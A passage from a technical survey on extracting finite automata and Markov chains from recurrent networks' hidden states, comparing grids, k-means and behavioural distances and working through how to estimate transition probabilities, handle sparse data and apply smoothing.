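The six points also show how clusters differ from a grid. Both coordinates run from 0 to 10, so dividing each into five equal intervals gives boxes with sides of length 2.

| | Grid of 5 × 5 boxes | k-means with k = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Empty cells | 21 of 25 | None |
| A, B and C | Three boxes | One cluster |
| D, E and F | One box | One cluster |
| New point (5, 4), between the groups | An empty box | Cluster of A, B and C |
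| New point (30, 30), far from all data | 22 steps from the nearest occupied box | Cluster of D, E and F |

The grid splits the group of A, B and C because cuts pass through it, and keeps D, E and F together only because no cut happens to pass between them. k-means finds both groups, but only because k is set to 2, the correct number. With k = 3, it would have to split one of them.

k-means puts (30, 30) in the same cluster as F, so a monitor that sees only cluster labels would notice nothing. A simple cut-off is the largest distance from each centre to a training point in its cluster. Here it is about 1.4 for both clusters, while (30, 30) is almost 30 from its centre. A Gaussian mixture has the same weakness if it reports only the most likely cluster, but its density p(z) is very low at such a point and can trigger an alarm. *DeepSeer*'s complaint about points outside the grid therefore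 depends on the purpose. A tool for explaining predictions needs a state for every input, while a detector of unusual inputs benefits when some inputs have none.

The grid needs little computation only when it is used with PCA, and without PCA, k-means needs much less. Marzouk ran both methods on the same networks, with the grid covering every hidden neuron. For LSTMs and GRUs with 50 neurons, the grid took 24 to 44 seconds and k-means with 15 clusters took 2 to 5 seconds. With 100 or 150 neurons, the grid ran out of memory, while k-means finished in under nine seconds.

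For each type of network Marzouk tested, the grid recovered the correct DFA from at most 20% of the networks, and usually from none. k-means recovered it from 20% to 100%, and L* from 60% to 100%. k-means tended to succeed less often on larger networks. On the first Tomita grammar, it succeeded with 80% of LSTMs with 50 neurons and 20% of those with 150. These results favour clusters over a grid on all neurons, but they provide little evidence about grids applied after PCA, which Marzouk did not test.

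### Training a network for extraction

The experiments above used networks trained in the ordinary way. In January 2026, Ginn and colleagues instead changed the network and its training to make its hidden states easier to cluster. They wanted to obtain finite-state transducers, which are automata that write output symbols as they read input. For example, a transducer can turn "run" with tags for the third person singular into "runs".

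The networks were simple, with one layer, and were trained to predict each output symbol from the current hidden state and the next input symbol, which is the same form a transducer's transitions take. This objective gives the network feedback at every step, whereas a classifier normally gets it only at the end of the string.

They also penalised the spectral norm of the weight matrices that update the hidden state. This norm, written ‖W‖, is the largest factor by which a matrix W can stretch a vector. The tanh function never increases differences, so if two hidden states h and h′ receive the same input x, then

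|f(h, x) − f(h′, x)| ≤ ‖W‖ · |h − h′|,

where W is the matrix applied to the hidden state. With a norm of 0.5, the distance between them at least halves at every step, and after ten steps it has shrunk by a factor of 1,024 or more. Hidden states in the same cluster then tend to stay together. But the network also forgets, since any two histories become almost indistinguishable after enough shared inputs. Marzouk had pointed out in 2020 that a norm below 1 pushes the network towards an automaton with a single state. The penalty therefore has to be weak enough to leave the network the memory its task requires.

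After training the network, Ginn and colleagues ran k-means with at least 50 clusters and took the most common transition for each symbol. Where frequent transitions conflicted, they could split the cluster. They also ran artificial strings through the network to record transitions missing from the training data. Without these strings, accuracy fell by up to 8 percentage points on word inflection and on predicting pronunciation from spelling. Two other clustering algorithms were not clearly better than k-means.

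The extracted transducers' accuracy on inflection in 22 languages ranged from 38% for Tagalog to 99% for Chewa. In nine languages, it was within five percentage points of the accuracy of transducers written by experts. Pronunciation was harder, with accuracies from 6% to 60%, partly because the sound of a letter often depends on later letters that the network has not yet read. The extracted transducers were also large. For Cebuano, the extracted transducer matched the expert's accuracy of 86.5% but had 280 states, while the expert's had 30.

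The new training objective mattered less than Ginn and colleagues had expected. They compared it on four data sets with training the network to classify strings and with training it to predict the next pair of input and output symbols. Their objective gave the best transducer on two data sets, and each alternative was best on one of the others. Ordinary classifiers may therefore be about as easy to cluster as networks trained for transduction. Ginn and colleagues also reported that the spectral penalty made extraction more reliable, but they published no comparison without it, so the size of its effect is unknown.

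An ordinary LSTM or GRU has neither the penalty nor the simple update rule, so clustering its hidden states will probably produce more clusters than the task needs and many conflicting transitions, which a Markov chain represents as probabilities. Retraining with a penalty might reduce the conflicts, but it produces a different network that may have different faults, so it does not help someone who needs to check a network already in use.

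## Whether nearby hidden states behave alike

Grids and clustering both put nearby hidden states in the same cell, which helps only if those states also behave alike. Dong and colleagues explicitly state that clustering relies on the assumption that nearby hidden states behave similarly, and that a grid relies on the same assumption about states whose values fall in the same intervals. States behave similarly if they lead to similar outputs now and after any further inputs. A Markov chain depends mostly on the states in a cell having similar futures, because its probabilities describe where those states go next.

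Hou and Zhou argue that sequences with similar beginnings should leave the network in similar hidden states. A partition needs the converse, that similar hidden states lead to similar behaviour. They also plotted 400 hidden states from each of four types of network and counted about ten groups in three of the plots. But they drew the plots with t-SNE, which flattens vectors to two dimensions while keeping close neighbours together and can exaggerate the gaps between groups.

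### How far two states can drift apart

The bound behind Ginn and colleagues' penalty also applies to other networks if we replace ‖W‖ with L, the largest factor by which one update can stretch the distance between two hidden states that receive the same input. States that start at distance d are then at most L^t · d apart after t steps. With d = 0.01 and L = 1.2, the limit is 0.06 after ten steps, 0.38 after 20 and 2.4 after 30. Two states of a single tanh neuron are never more than 2 apart, so the limit after 30 steps gives no information about them. The bound is therefore reassuring only when L is below 1 or t is small.

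However, L describes the worst case over the whole space. For example, a network with one neuron and the update h(t+1) = tanh(2h(t) + x(t)) has L = 2. While the input is 0, every positive hidden state moves towards 0.96 and every negative one towards −0.96, so the neuron can store one bit. The table shows how two pairs of hidden states change over time.

| Steps | Distance, starting from 0.01 and −0.01 | Distance, starting from 0.8 and 0.9 |
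|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.025 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.005 |
| 5 | 0.61 | below 0.001 |
| 10 | 1.91 | below 0.001 |

The pair that starts five times closer together ends with opposite bits. Any network that stores a distinction for a long time has a border like the one at 0, where tiny differences grow. The premise that nearby states behave alike can still hold for the recorded hidden states if training keeps them away from such borders. Ginn and colleagues' penalty avoids these borders by pushing L below 1, but this weakens the network's memory.

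Kolen warned about this situation. An observer who records only that the neuron is "near 0" sees a state with two possible futures, even though the network is deterministic.

Nearby hidden states can also produce different output labels. Suppose the one-neuron network assigns the positive label a probability of σ(5h), where σ is the sigmoid function, and chooses the more probable label. The probability is 0.512 at h = 0.01 and 0.488 at h = −0.01. These probabilities are close because the output function is continuous, but the labels are opposite. A cell that contains both states has no single correct label, so it is safer to store the cell's average output probability.

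### Four ways to measure distance

Which states count as close also depends on the distance. Four are relevant here:

- Euclidean distance, the square root of Σ (h_i − h′_i)², which k-means uses in squared form.
- The sum of coordinate differences, Σ |h_i − h′_i|.
- Cosine distance, 1 − h · h′ / (|h| |h′|), which depends on the angle between two vectors and ignores their lengths.
- Rescaled Euclidean distance, which divides each coordinate by its standard deviation in the recordings first.

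Suppose three hidden states are A = (0.4, 0.2), B = (0.1, 0.5) and C = (0.9, 0.2), and the standard deviations are 0.5 and 0.2.

| Distance | A to B | A to C | Nearest to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 0.42 | 0.50 | B |
| Sum of differences | 0.60 | 0.50 | C |
| Cosine | 0.39 | 0.03 | C |
| Rescaled Euclidean | 1.62 | 1.00 | C |

Whether A behaves like B or C depends on the network. A behaves like C if the network's output changes when the second number passes 0.3, and like B if the output changes when the first number passes 0.6.

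Rescaling gives more weight to directions in which the hidden states vary little. This helps if the output depends on such a direction and hurts if the direction contains only noise. Du and colleagues' grid distance has a similar effect because they divide each axis's own range into equal steps.

Cosine distance treats (0.1, 0.1) and (0.9, 0.9) as identical, which is a mistake if the network stores information in the length of the vector. When all vectors have the same length, cosine and Euclidean distance rank neighbours identically. *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* (Merrill and Tsilivis, 2022) proves that for vectors of length 1, the squared Euclidean distance is exactly twice the cosine distance. Hidden states have nearly equal lengths when the network is saturated, meaning all its tanh neurons are close to −1 or 1.

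Merrill and Tsilivis start with one automaton state per input history. They merge two states if the cosine distance between their hidden states is below a threshold κ and the network accepts both histories or rejects both. In a saturated network with 100 neurons, changing the sign of one neuron gives a cosine distance of 0.02, so their usual threshold of 0.01 keeps even these states separate. On the second Tomita grammar, κ = 0.5 merged so many states that the automaton accepted only the empty string. κ = 0.01 gave a correct automaton with many redundant states, which a standard algorithm reduced to the minimum of two.

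No controlled study seems to have compared these distances on recurrent networks. Hou and Zhou doubted that plain Euclidean distance was the best choice, but their alternative still used it and only added word positions to the vectors. Merrill and Tsilivis compared their method, which uses cosine distance, with k-means using 20 clusters. Both methods recovered the first six Tomita grammars. On the seventh, the automata from their method averaged 99.6% accuracy, and those from k-means averaged 57.4%. This does not show that cosine distance is better, because the two methods also group states differently, and only Merrill and Tsilivis's method checks the accept or reject label before merging states.

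### Hidden states against known automata

Artificial languages allow a direct test of the premise. In the smallest DFA for a language, two input histories lead to the same state exactly when every continuation is either accepted after both or rejected after both. The DFA state therefore captures everything about the past that affects whether a continuation is accepted. All the hidden states in a good cell should correspond to the same DFA state.

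In *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth*, Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues (2023) ran this test on 59 regular languages whose automata had up to 12 states. They trained 1,416 simple, LSTM and GRU networks and kept the 1,350 that were at least 80% accurate. For each network, they recorded about 10,000 hidden states, along with the automaton state that the same input reached.

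They measured how mixed a cell is by its ambiguity,

−Σ p_q log_n p_q, with the sum running over the automaton states q,

where p_q is the share of the cell's hidden states that correspond to q, and n is the number of automaton states. Ambiguity is 0 if the cell contains only one automaton state and 1 if it contains all of them equally. With n = 4, a cell with a 90:10 mix of two states has an ambiguity of 0.23.

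They first trained two linear classifiers, which separate classes with flat boundaries, to predict the automaton state from the hidden state. Logistic regression classified every hidden state correctly in 1,235 networks (91%), and linear discriminant analysis did so in 1,003 (74%). They trained and tested the classifiers on the same hidden states, but a linear classifier is unlikely to separate 10,000 hidden states perfectly by chance.

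They then ran k-means, which uses only the hidden states. The table shows how many networks had an ambiguity of 0 in every cluster, and the average ambiguity over all networks, with larger clusters weighted more heavily.

| Number of clusters | Perfect clusterings | Share of networks | Average ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| n − 1 | 42 | 3% | 0.43 |
| n | 49 | 4% | 0.40 |
| n + 1 | 68 | 5% | 0.36 |
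| 2n | 209 | 15% | 0.20 |
| 4n | 432 | 32% | 0.07 |
| 6n | 629 | 47% | 0.03 |
| 8n | 783 | 58% | 0.02 |

The 42 perfect results with n − 1 clusters are possible only if the recordings missed at least one automaton state.

K-means almost always failed when given the correct number of clusters, even though flat boundaries usually existed. The earlier PCA example, with hidden states (1, 0.1), (1, −0.1), (−1, 0.1) and (−1, −0.1), shows how this can happen. The line h₂ = 0 separates the two outputs, but with k = 2, k-means groups the points by h₁ because this gives a total squared distance to the cluster centres of 0.04, compared with 4 for the correct grouping. With k = 4, each point has its own cluster, so no cluster mixes the outputs.

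Extra clusters may also match how networks store automaton states. Muškardin and colleagues describe a hand-built network whose hidden states form a separate group for each pair of automaton state and input symbol. If trained networks do something similar, each automaton state corresponds to several groups, so k has to be several times n.

Low ambiguity is easy to achieve with enough clusters, since a cluster with one member is never mixed. This is not a serious concern at k = 8n, which gave 67 clusters on average, or about 150 hidden states per cluster. Mean shift, which looks for dense regions and sets the number of clusters itself, does raise the concern. At its finest setting it was perfect for 1,331 networks, but it produced an average of 391 clusters from about 2,500 hidden states, and more than 1,400 in one case. DBSCAN, which links points within a set radius, was perfect for at most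 639 networks.

GRUs gave the least ambiguous clusters, and simple networks with ReLU neurons, whose values have no upper limit, gave the most ambiguous. At k = 8n, at least three quarters of the GRU clusters had an ambiguity of 0. In three networks that Muškardin and colleagues followed through training, ambiguity fell as accuracy rose, with rank correlations between −0.87 and −0.96.

Even at k = 8n, the worst network had an average ambiguity of 0.67. Muškardin and colleagues conclude that safety-critical applications should not rely on clustering alone, and suggest learning a probabilistic automaton over the clusters to reduce the effect of mixed clusters. They also had known automaton states with which to train a classifier or choose k, which an analyst with a film-review network does not have.

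*Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) reports similar evidence from networks that classify sentences by what the user wants. The final hidden states formed clusters by intent, and each cluster's centre pointed in the same direction as the output layer's weights for that intent. This suggests that nearby states at the end of a sentence produce similar outputs, but not that nearby states in the middle of a sentence go on to behave alike. In GRUs with larger hidden layers, the clusters were wider and further from the initial hidden state, so a distance threshold that suits one network may not suit another.

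### When the network merges automaton states

Using classifiers, Muškardin and colleagues usually found a separate region of hidden states for each automaton state, but an earlier study often did not. In *Representing Formal Languages* (2019), Michalenko, Shah and colleagues trained one network on each of about 500 regular languages, whose minimal DFAs had up to 14 states, and then trained decoders to predict the automaton state from the hidden state. Accuracy was generally not very high, and it was lower for larger automata. Non-linear decoders did no better than linear ones, so non-linear boundaries between regions were not the main problem.

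They next merged automaton states into larger groups, at each step choosing the pair whose merger most improved decoding. Any merger raises accuracy because it leaves fewer answers to choose from, but these mergers raised it more than random ones did. A few mergers were usually enough for high accuracy. For a language of simple email addresses, the procedure merged two states in which the automaton reads a run of letters from a to d, at different places in the address. For a language of dates, it tended to merge states that stood for the same position in the string.

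After merging, the same symbol may lead from one state to two different successors. The merged automaton accepts every string in the original language and possibly others.

Differences in training may explain why the two studies disagree. Michalenko and colleagues used 1,000 strings per language and accepted networks above a threshold accuracy. Muškardin and colleagues used 50,000 and aimed for perfect accuracy on validation data. If two input strings leave a deterministic network in exactly the same hidden state, it must give the same outputs for any continuation. A network that gives the correct output for every continuation therefore cannot completely merge two states of the smallest DFA, but a less accurate network can.

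### How equivalent states merge during training

*Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, by van Rossem and Saxe, tracks a network's hidden states during training. The task is streaming parity, in which the network reads 0s and 1s and outputs whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. A DFA needs only two states for this. Van Rossem and Saxe trained a network with 100 neurons on all sequences of up to ten symbols. They counted two histories as one state if the distance between their hidden states was below 1% of the hidden states' standard deviation.

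At first the network had few states. It then learned the training data by giving each history its own hidden state, like the branches of a tree. Once the training error reached zero, many of these states merged, and the network began to answer correctly on sequences far longer than any in training. Van Rossem and Saxe tested it on lengths of up to 10,000. The average distance between hidden states never fell during training, so the mergers were not a side effect of the whole space shrinking.

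They explain the mergers by continuity. Suppose two histories require the same outputs from now on, and the network is already right about one of them. Moving the other hidden state closer also moves its outputs towards the correct ones, so training tends to bring the two together. In their simplified model, two nearby states merge if they require the same outputs after every continuation in the training data and

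C < N · G^(n − m).

Here N is the number of those continuations, n is the length of the shortest one, and m is the length of the shorter history. G is the average factor by which an update shrinks distances at the start of training, and C is a constant that depends on the architecture. Since G is below 1, the right-hand side grows with m, so long histories merge more easily than short ones. More data and smaller initial weights also make merging easier.

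All 103,460 pairs that merged agreed on every future output, which strongly supports the premise for very small distances. This does not show whether the premise holds for clusters or grid boxes, which are usually far wider than 1% of a standard deviation. Many pairs that agreed on every future output never merged, especially those with short histories, so the converse is false. The extracted automaton therefore had many more than two states, although removing the redundant ones left the correct two-state DFA. A partition based on distance will likewise tend to contain several cells that behave identically.

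Merging can continue after a network has learned its task. Merrill and Tsilivis trained networks that reached 100% accuracy within two passes through the training data. With further training, the number of states they extracted tended to keep falling on six of the seven Tomita grammars. On the sixth Tomita grammar, they needed far fewer strings to extract a correct automaton after 20 passes than after two. A partition is therefore more likely to work if training continues long after the network's accuracy becomes acceptable.

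### Comparing behaviour instead of position

The alternative is to measure how differently the network behaves from two hidden states, wherever they lie. One such behavioural distance is

D_k(h, h′) = max ½ Σ |p(y given h, w) − p(y given h′, w)|.

The sum runs over the possible outputs y, and the maximum over all input sequences w of up to k symbols. With k = 0, the formula compares only the present outputs. With larger k, it also compares the outputs after up to k more input symbols.

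In the one-neuron example, the states 0.01 and −0.01 are only 0.02 apart but end with opposite bits, while 0.01 and 0.9 are 0.89 apart but give the same label at every step as long as the input stays at 0. Grouping states by Euclidean distance would put 0.01 in the same cell as −0.01 instead of 0.9, even though 0.9 is the state that behaves like it.

Testing every continuation can take a lot of computation. With two input symbols, there are 2,047 sequences of up to ten symbols, which is manageable for one pair of states. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are a trillion sequences of three words. The number of pairs also grows quickly, and 10,000 recorded hidden states form about 50 million of them. Testing a random sample of continuations takes much less computation, but it can miss the one that distinguishes two states.

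Comparing states one step at a time avoids listing whole futures. *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence* (2017) does this for Markov chains with labeled states. Two states are approximately bisimilar if they have the same label and their probabilities of moving to each group of similar states differ by at most a small ε. The paper bounds how much the probabilities of label sequences can then differ. Roughly, if two processes can be matched with probability 1 − ε at each step, they stay matched for k steps with probability (1 − ε)^k, so the difference is at most 1 − (1 − ε)^k, or about 0.1 when ε = 0.01 and k = 10. This error grows no faster than k · ε, whereas the geometric limit L^t · d grows exponentially when L is above 1. But the comparison requires transition probabilities, which for hidden states depend on how often each input occurs.

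Dong and colleagues combine the two approaches. After clustering the hidden states, they arrange the sequences of clusters in a tree and merge two nodes only if they end in the same cluster and have similar futures. In their example with 100 sequences, 30 begin with clusters a, b, and a third of those continue to a. Another 20 begin with b, and half of those continue to b. The nodes for "a, b" and "b" both end in b, but their futures differ, so a strict test keeps them apart. The method can separate hidden states that k-means put in one cluster, provided that different sequences of clusters led to them.

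Other methods draw the cells according to the network's behaviour. Jacobsson, Frank and Federici, in *Automated Abstraction of Dynamic Neural Systems for Natural Language Processing*, extract finite models by partitioning a network's behaviour, without regard to its architecture or weights. Marble, a later tool for recurrent networks, splits cells according to how robust the network's outputs are.

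An analyst who prefers a grid or k-means can still use behavioural distance to check the resulting cells. The analyst draws pairs of hidden states from the same cell, feeds both states the same randomly chosen continuations, and records how often their outputs differ. For 1,000 pairs, with 100 continuations of ten inputs per pair, the check takes two million network updates, far fewer than Du and colleagues needed to record the hidden states for *DeepCruiser*.

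## Estimating transition probabilities from traces

The same formula turns counted moves into probabilities whether the cells are boxes or clusters. If n(i, j) is the number of moves from cell i to cell j, and n(i) is the number of all moves out of i, the estimated transition probability is

P(i, j) = n(i, j) / n(i).

Suppose a network reads three strings of three symbols each, and its traces pass through these cells:

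- Trace 1: 1, 2, 2, 3
- Trace 2: 1, 1, 2, 3
- Trace 3: 1, 2, 1, 2

| From cell | Moves to 1 | Moves to 2 | Moves to 3 | All moves out | Estimated probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 5 | 0.2, 0.8, 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Undefined |

The estimated transition matrix makes the recorded sequences at least as probable as any other transition matrix on these cells would. *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems* (2025) proves this for a chain built from a single trace.

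Transition counts must include repeated pairs of hidden states, but in *DeepStellar*, Du and colleagues write the formula as the size of a set, which contains each pair only once. Every trace starts from the zero vector, so if 100 inputs begin with the same word, the same pair occurs 100 times, and counting it once would make a common transition look rare.

### The end of a trace

Trace 3 visits cell 2 twice but leaves it only once, because the trace ends there. The program therefore divides by the number of moves out of a cell, not by the number of visits. Cell 3 is a bigger problem because no trace leaves it, yet every row of a Markov chain's transition matrix must sum to 1.

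One remedy is to give cell 3 a transition to itself with probability 1. The chain then reaches cell 3 from cell 1 with probability 1, although trace 3 never reached it. The error arises because the chain keeps running past the point where trace 3 stopped.

The other remedy is to add a permanent state for each outcome. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) does this for records of language-model agents, which end in success or failure. Suppose the network accepts the first two strings and rejects the third. Cell 3 then moves to Accept with probability 1, and cell 2 has five moves out instead of four: one each to cell 1, cell 2 and Reject, and two to cell 3. If a₁ and a₂ are the probabilities of acceptance from cells 1 and 2, then

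a₁ = 0.2a₁ + 0.8a₂ and a₂ = 0.2a₁ + 0.2a₂ + 0.4,

so both equal 2/3, which is the share of strings the network accepted.

If every trace runs to an outcome, a chain with the observed transition proportions reaches each outcome in the same share of runs as in the recordings. This is because the recorded arrivals at each cell, including starts, equal the departures. The match holds even if the sequence of cells is not Markov, so a correct overall acceptance rate on the recorded data is no evidence that the chain is a good model.

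Some traces stop before the network has finished. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* counts the moves observed in such a trace but does not add a move to an outcome. If many traces are cut off, the estimated probability of finishing at any given step is too low.

### Why a deterministic network gives probabilities

Because the network is deterministic, the probabilities must come from what the chain leaves out. Take a network with a single neuron, no squashing function, and the update

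h(t+1) = (h(t) + x(t)) / 2,

where each input is 0 or 1 and h(0) = 0. Divide the hidden states into three cells: Low (below 0.25), Middle (from 0.25 to just below 0.75) and High (0.75 and above). The table shows where the network goes from the Middle cell.

| Hidden state | Next input is 0 | Next input is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 to just below 0.5 | Low | Middle |
| 0.5 to just below 0.75 | Middle | High |

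The hidden state and the input together determine the next cell, but the chain records neither. Suppose the inputs are fair coin flips. The hidden state is in the lower half of the Middle cell if the last two inputs were 1 and then 0, and in the upper half if they were 0 and then 1. The two orders are equally likely, so each of the four outcomes in the table has probability 1/4. The chain therefore goes from Middle to Low with probability 1/4, stays in Middle with probability 1/2, and goes to High with probability 1/4.

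The probabilities thus come from two sources, the distribution of the next input and the unknown position of the hidden state inside its cell. Recording the input removes the first source, and in this example cutting the Middle cell at 0.5 removes the second. The position depends on earlier inputs, because the network always starts from the same hidden state.

Changing the inputs changes the chain, even though the network and the partition stay the same:

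| Inputs | Middle to Low | Middle to Middle | Middle to High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin flips | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 with probability 0.9, independently | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| 0 and 1 in strict alternation | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Half of the inputs are 1s in both the alternating and fair-coin sequences, so the order of the inputs matters as well as their frequency. If a monitor applies a chain extracted from film reviews to another kind of text, an alarm may reflect the different text rather than a network failure.

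### Dropping or keeping the input

In an MDP built from the coin-flip inputs, a 0 leads from the Middle cell to Low or Middle with probability 1/2 each, and a 1 leads to Middle or High with probability 1/2 each. These probabilities stay the same when 1s become more common, so an analyst can reweight them for a new mix of inputs. If 1s have probability 0.9, reweighting gives the correct probability of moving from Middle to High, 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45.

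Reweighting fails when the inputs alternate, because every 0 then arrives while the hidden state is in the upper half of the Middle cell, so it always leads back to Middle. Even after reweighting, the hidden state's position inside the cell depends on which sequences the analyst recorded.

For worst-case questions, *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) defines the value of a state as the highest probability of reaching the goal under any strategy. A strategy chooses an action in each state, and here the actions are inputs. In the DTMC from coin flips, the probability of going from Middle to High within two steps is 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.375. In the MDP, the best strategy is to choose input 1 both times, which gives a probability of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

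The network's true maximum is 1, because two 1s in a row take every hidden state in the Middle cell to High. The MDP's maximum is lower because the MDP draws a new random position in the cell at each step, whereas in the network the first 1 always puts the hidden state in the upper half of the cell or beyond. The maximum a model checker computes for an extracted MDP is therefore not a safe upper bound for the network.

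| Question | DTMC | MDP |
|---|---|---|
| How often does the network reach a cell on inputs like the recorded ones? | Yes | Yes, after adding the probabilities of the inputs |
| What happens if some inputs become more common? | No | Approximately |
| Which inputs make a cell most likely? | No | Yes, averaged over positions in each cell |
| Is a cell out of reach for every possible input sequence? | No | No |

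Keeping the input also means estimating many more probabilities from the same traces. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Weighted Automata Extraction and Explanation of Recurrent Neural Networks*, estimated a separate transition matrix for every word. They clustered the network's output probabilities instead of its hidden states, but the same shortage of data arises in both cases. One of their data sets contains news headlines with 205,927 words, of which 20,317 are distinct, and they estimate that the median word occurs about twice. With 40 clusters, most rows of such a word's matrix are empty.

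They compared three ways of filling the empty rows and measured fidelity on the headlines and on a set of comments labelled toxic or non-toxic.

| Content of an empty row | Headlines | Comments |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 26% | 57% |
| Equal probabilities | 60% | 86% |
| Moves borrowed from similar clusters | 80% | 91% |

The third method uses the transitions that the same word produced from other clusters, giving nearby clusters more weight. It gives these transitions a weight of 0.3 and adds a 0.7 probability of staying in the same cluster. When empty rows were filled with zeros or equal probabilities, fidelity fell as the number of clusters rose from 10 to 50, because more rows were empty. Wei and colleagues' choice of how to handle missing data changed fidelity by up to 54 percentage points for the same network and clusters.

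### Inputs that never repeat

If the inputs are real numbers, such as sensor readings, the same input rarely occurs twice, so the analyst can't estimate a separate matrix for each one and has to partition the inputs as well. In *DeepCruiser*, Du and colleagues partitioned them the same way as the hidden states.

*Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle, 2025) presents a method for very large or infinite input alphabets. A lattice automaton resembles a DFA, but each transition carries a range of inputs instead of a single symbol. The analyst divides the inputs into classes. The program then arranges the recorded sequences in a tree, where inputs of the same class follow the same branch, and widens the range on each branch to include every input assigned to it. Finally, it merges states by cosine distance and the accept or reject label,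 much as Merrill and Tsilivis do.

The analyst can also use the tree to check whether the input classes are fine enough. If two recorded sequences pass through the same classes but the network accepts one and rejects the other, the analyst has to divide the classes further.

Slimi and colleagues tested the method on the Tomita grammars and on a new version in which numbers from 0 to 10 replace one symbol and numbers from −10 to just below 0 replace the other. For all seven grammars in both versions, the automata had one to four states and a fidelity of 100%. The new version is an easy test of the input partition, because each language depends only on whether each number is negative. Speech and sensor data have no such obvious dividing line. The automata also contain no probabilities, although one could use the same input classes to count moves for an MDP.

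### How many visits are enough

If a cell has n independent moves out of it, the standard error of an estimated probability p is √(p(1 − p)/n). In the first example, the estimated probability of moving from cell 2 to cell 1 is 0.25, based on 4 moves out of cell 2, so its standard error is about 0.22. With 400 moves, it would be about 0.02.

By Hoeffding's inequality, for any p, the estimate is within √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ. For an error of at most 0.05 with 95% confidence, the bound requires n to be at least ln(40)/(2 × 0.05²) ≈ 737.8, which rounds up to 738.

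This bound is often wider than necessary. *What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) gives the example of a possibly loaded die that has not shown a particular face in five throws. At 90% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper limit of 0.55 on the probability of that face. The Clopper–Pearson interval, which uses the exact binomial distribution, lowers the limit to 0.45.

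A chain with m cells has up to m² transition probabilities, and the analyst usually wants all of them to be accurate at once. *Automatically 'Verifying' Discrete-Time Complex Systems through Learning, Abstraction and Refinement* (2016) divides the permitted risk δ among them. With the fraction in its logarithm the right way up (the paper prints it inverted), each cell needs

n ≥ ln(2m²/δ) / (2ε²)

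moves for an error of at most ε. With ε = δ = 0.05, this is 1,178 moves per cell for three cells and 3,264 for 553.

A finer partition therefore needs more visits per cell but gets fewer. The 44 million hidden states recorded for *DeepCruiser* average about 80,000 visits per cell with 553 cells. The finest grid in that paper has 263,106 occupied cells and averages only 167 visits per cell, while the formula requires 5,730. This requirement is conservative because most pairs of cells probably have no transition between them, but many cells must also have far fewer visits than the average.

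These calculations assume that the successors seen on different visits to a state are independent, as they are in a true Markov chain. *Markov Metrical Task Systems* (2026) describes this as an endless list of random successors prepared for each state, with each visit taking the next one. In a partitioned network, however, a trace may stay in one cell for 20 steps while its hidden state barely moves, so the 20 visits provide little more information than one.

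If each trace makes k visits to a cell and the average correlation between their outcomes is ρ, then n visits are equivalent to about n/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent visits. With 400 visits from 20 traces and ρ = 0.5, the equivalent number is 400/10.5, or about 38. The standard error for p = 0.25 is then 0.07 instead of 0.02.

A practical remedy is to resample whole traces, so that the spread of the estimates reflects the correlation within traces. The program randomly draws as many traces as the analyst recorded, with replacement, recalculates the probabilities, and repeats this many times. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* uses this method and keeps the clusters fixed. Clustering again for each new sample gave wider intervals, because the position of the cells is also uncertain. On the paper's simulated agent records, the widths of the intervals from resampling and from a formula that assumes independence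 differed by only about 0.01 at the median. The difference may be larger for hidden states from a real network.

The analyst should also decide in advance how many traces to record. Kueffner and colleagues show that an ordinary confidence interval loses its guarantee if the analyst keeps recording data until the interval looks narrow enough, and that most earlier methods of this kind make this mistake. Their own intervals remain valid no matter how often the analyst checks them.

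### Transitions with no recorded cases

A transition that never appears in the traces gets an estimated probability of zero, but it may still be possible. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026) notes that a transition with probability p or more stays unseen in y independent visits to its starting state with probability at most (1 − p)^y. For p = 0.001 and 1,000 visits, this bound is about 37%.

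A reachability result can depend on whether a transition probability is zero or just tiny. Kueffner and colleagues give the example of a coin tossed until it lands heads. The probability of eventually seeing heads is 1 if heads is possible and 0 otherwise, and we can't tell the two cases apart from a run of tails, however long.

Additive smoothing avoids zeros by adding a small number α to every count:

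P(i, j) = (n(i, j) + α) / (n(i) + αm),

where m is the number of possible successors. Suppose a chain has two states, Normal and Fault, and all 1,000 recorded moves from Normal lead back to Normal.

| α | Fault at the next step | Fault within 1,000 steps | Fault eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.01 | 0.00001 | 1% | 100% |
| 1 | 0.001 | 63% | 100% |

The recordings are the same in every row, so the differences come only from α. The model checker reports that a fault is impossible without smoothing and certain to happen eventually with any smoothing. *Mixing time estimation in reversible Markov chains from a single sample path* (2017) points out that smoothing every entry makes every transition possible. A smoothed chain therefore can't be used to determine whether a cell is reachable.

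A range is more informative than a single estimate. If 1,000 independent steps contain no fault, then with 95% confidence the probability of a fault per step is at most 0.003. The probability of a fault within the next 1,000 steps could then be anything from 0 to 95%.

Smoothing can also overwhelm the data when there are many cells. With 553 cells, α = 1 and 100 moves out of a cell, the added counts make up 85% of the total. Even in the example with three traces, smoothing with α = 1 over the three cells and two outcomes lowers the probability of acceptance from 0.67 to 0.53. Restricting the added counts to plausible successors, such as neighbouring boxes on a grid, reduces this distortion.

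An analyst who has the network can also look for missing transitions directly, by starting the network from hidden states recorded in a cell, giving it inputs that did not occur there, and recording which cells the next states fall in. Ginn and colleagues used artificial strings for a similar purpose.

### Covering the recordings and covering the network

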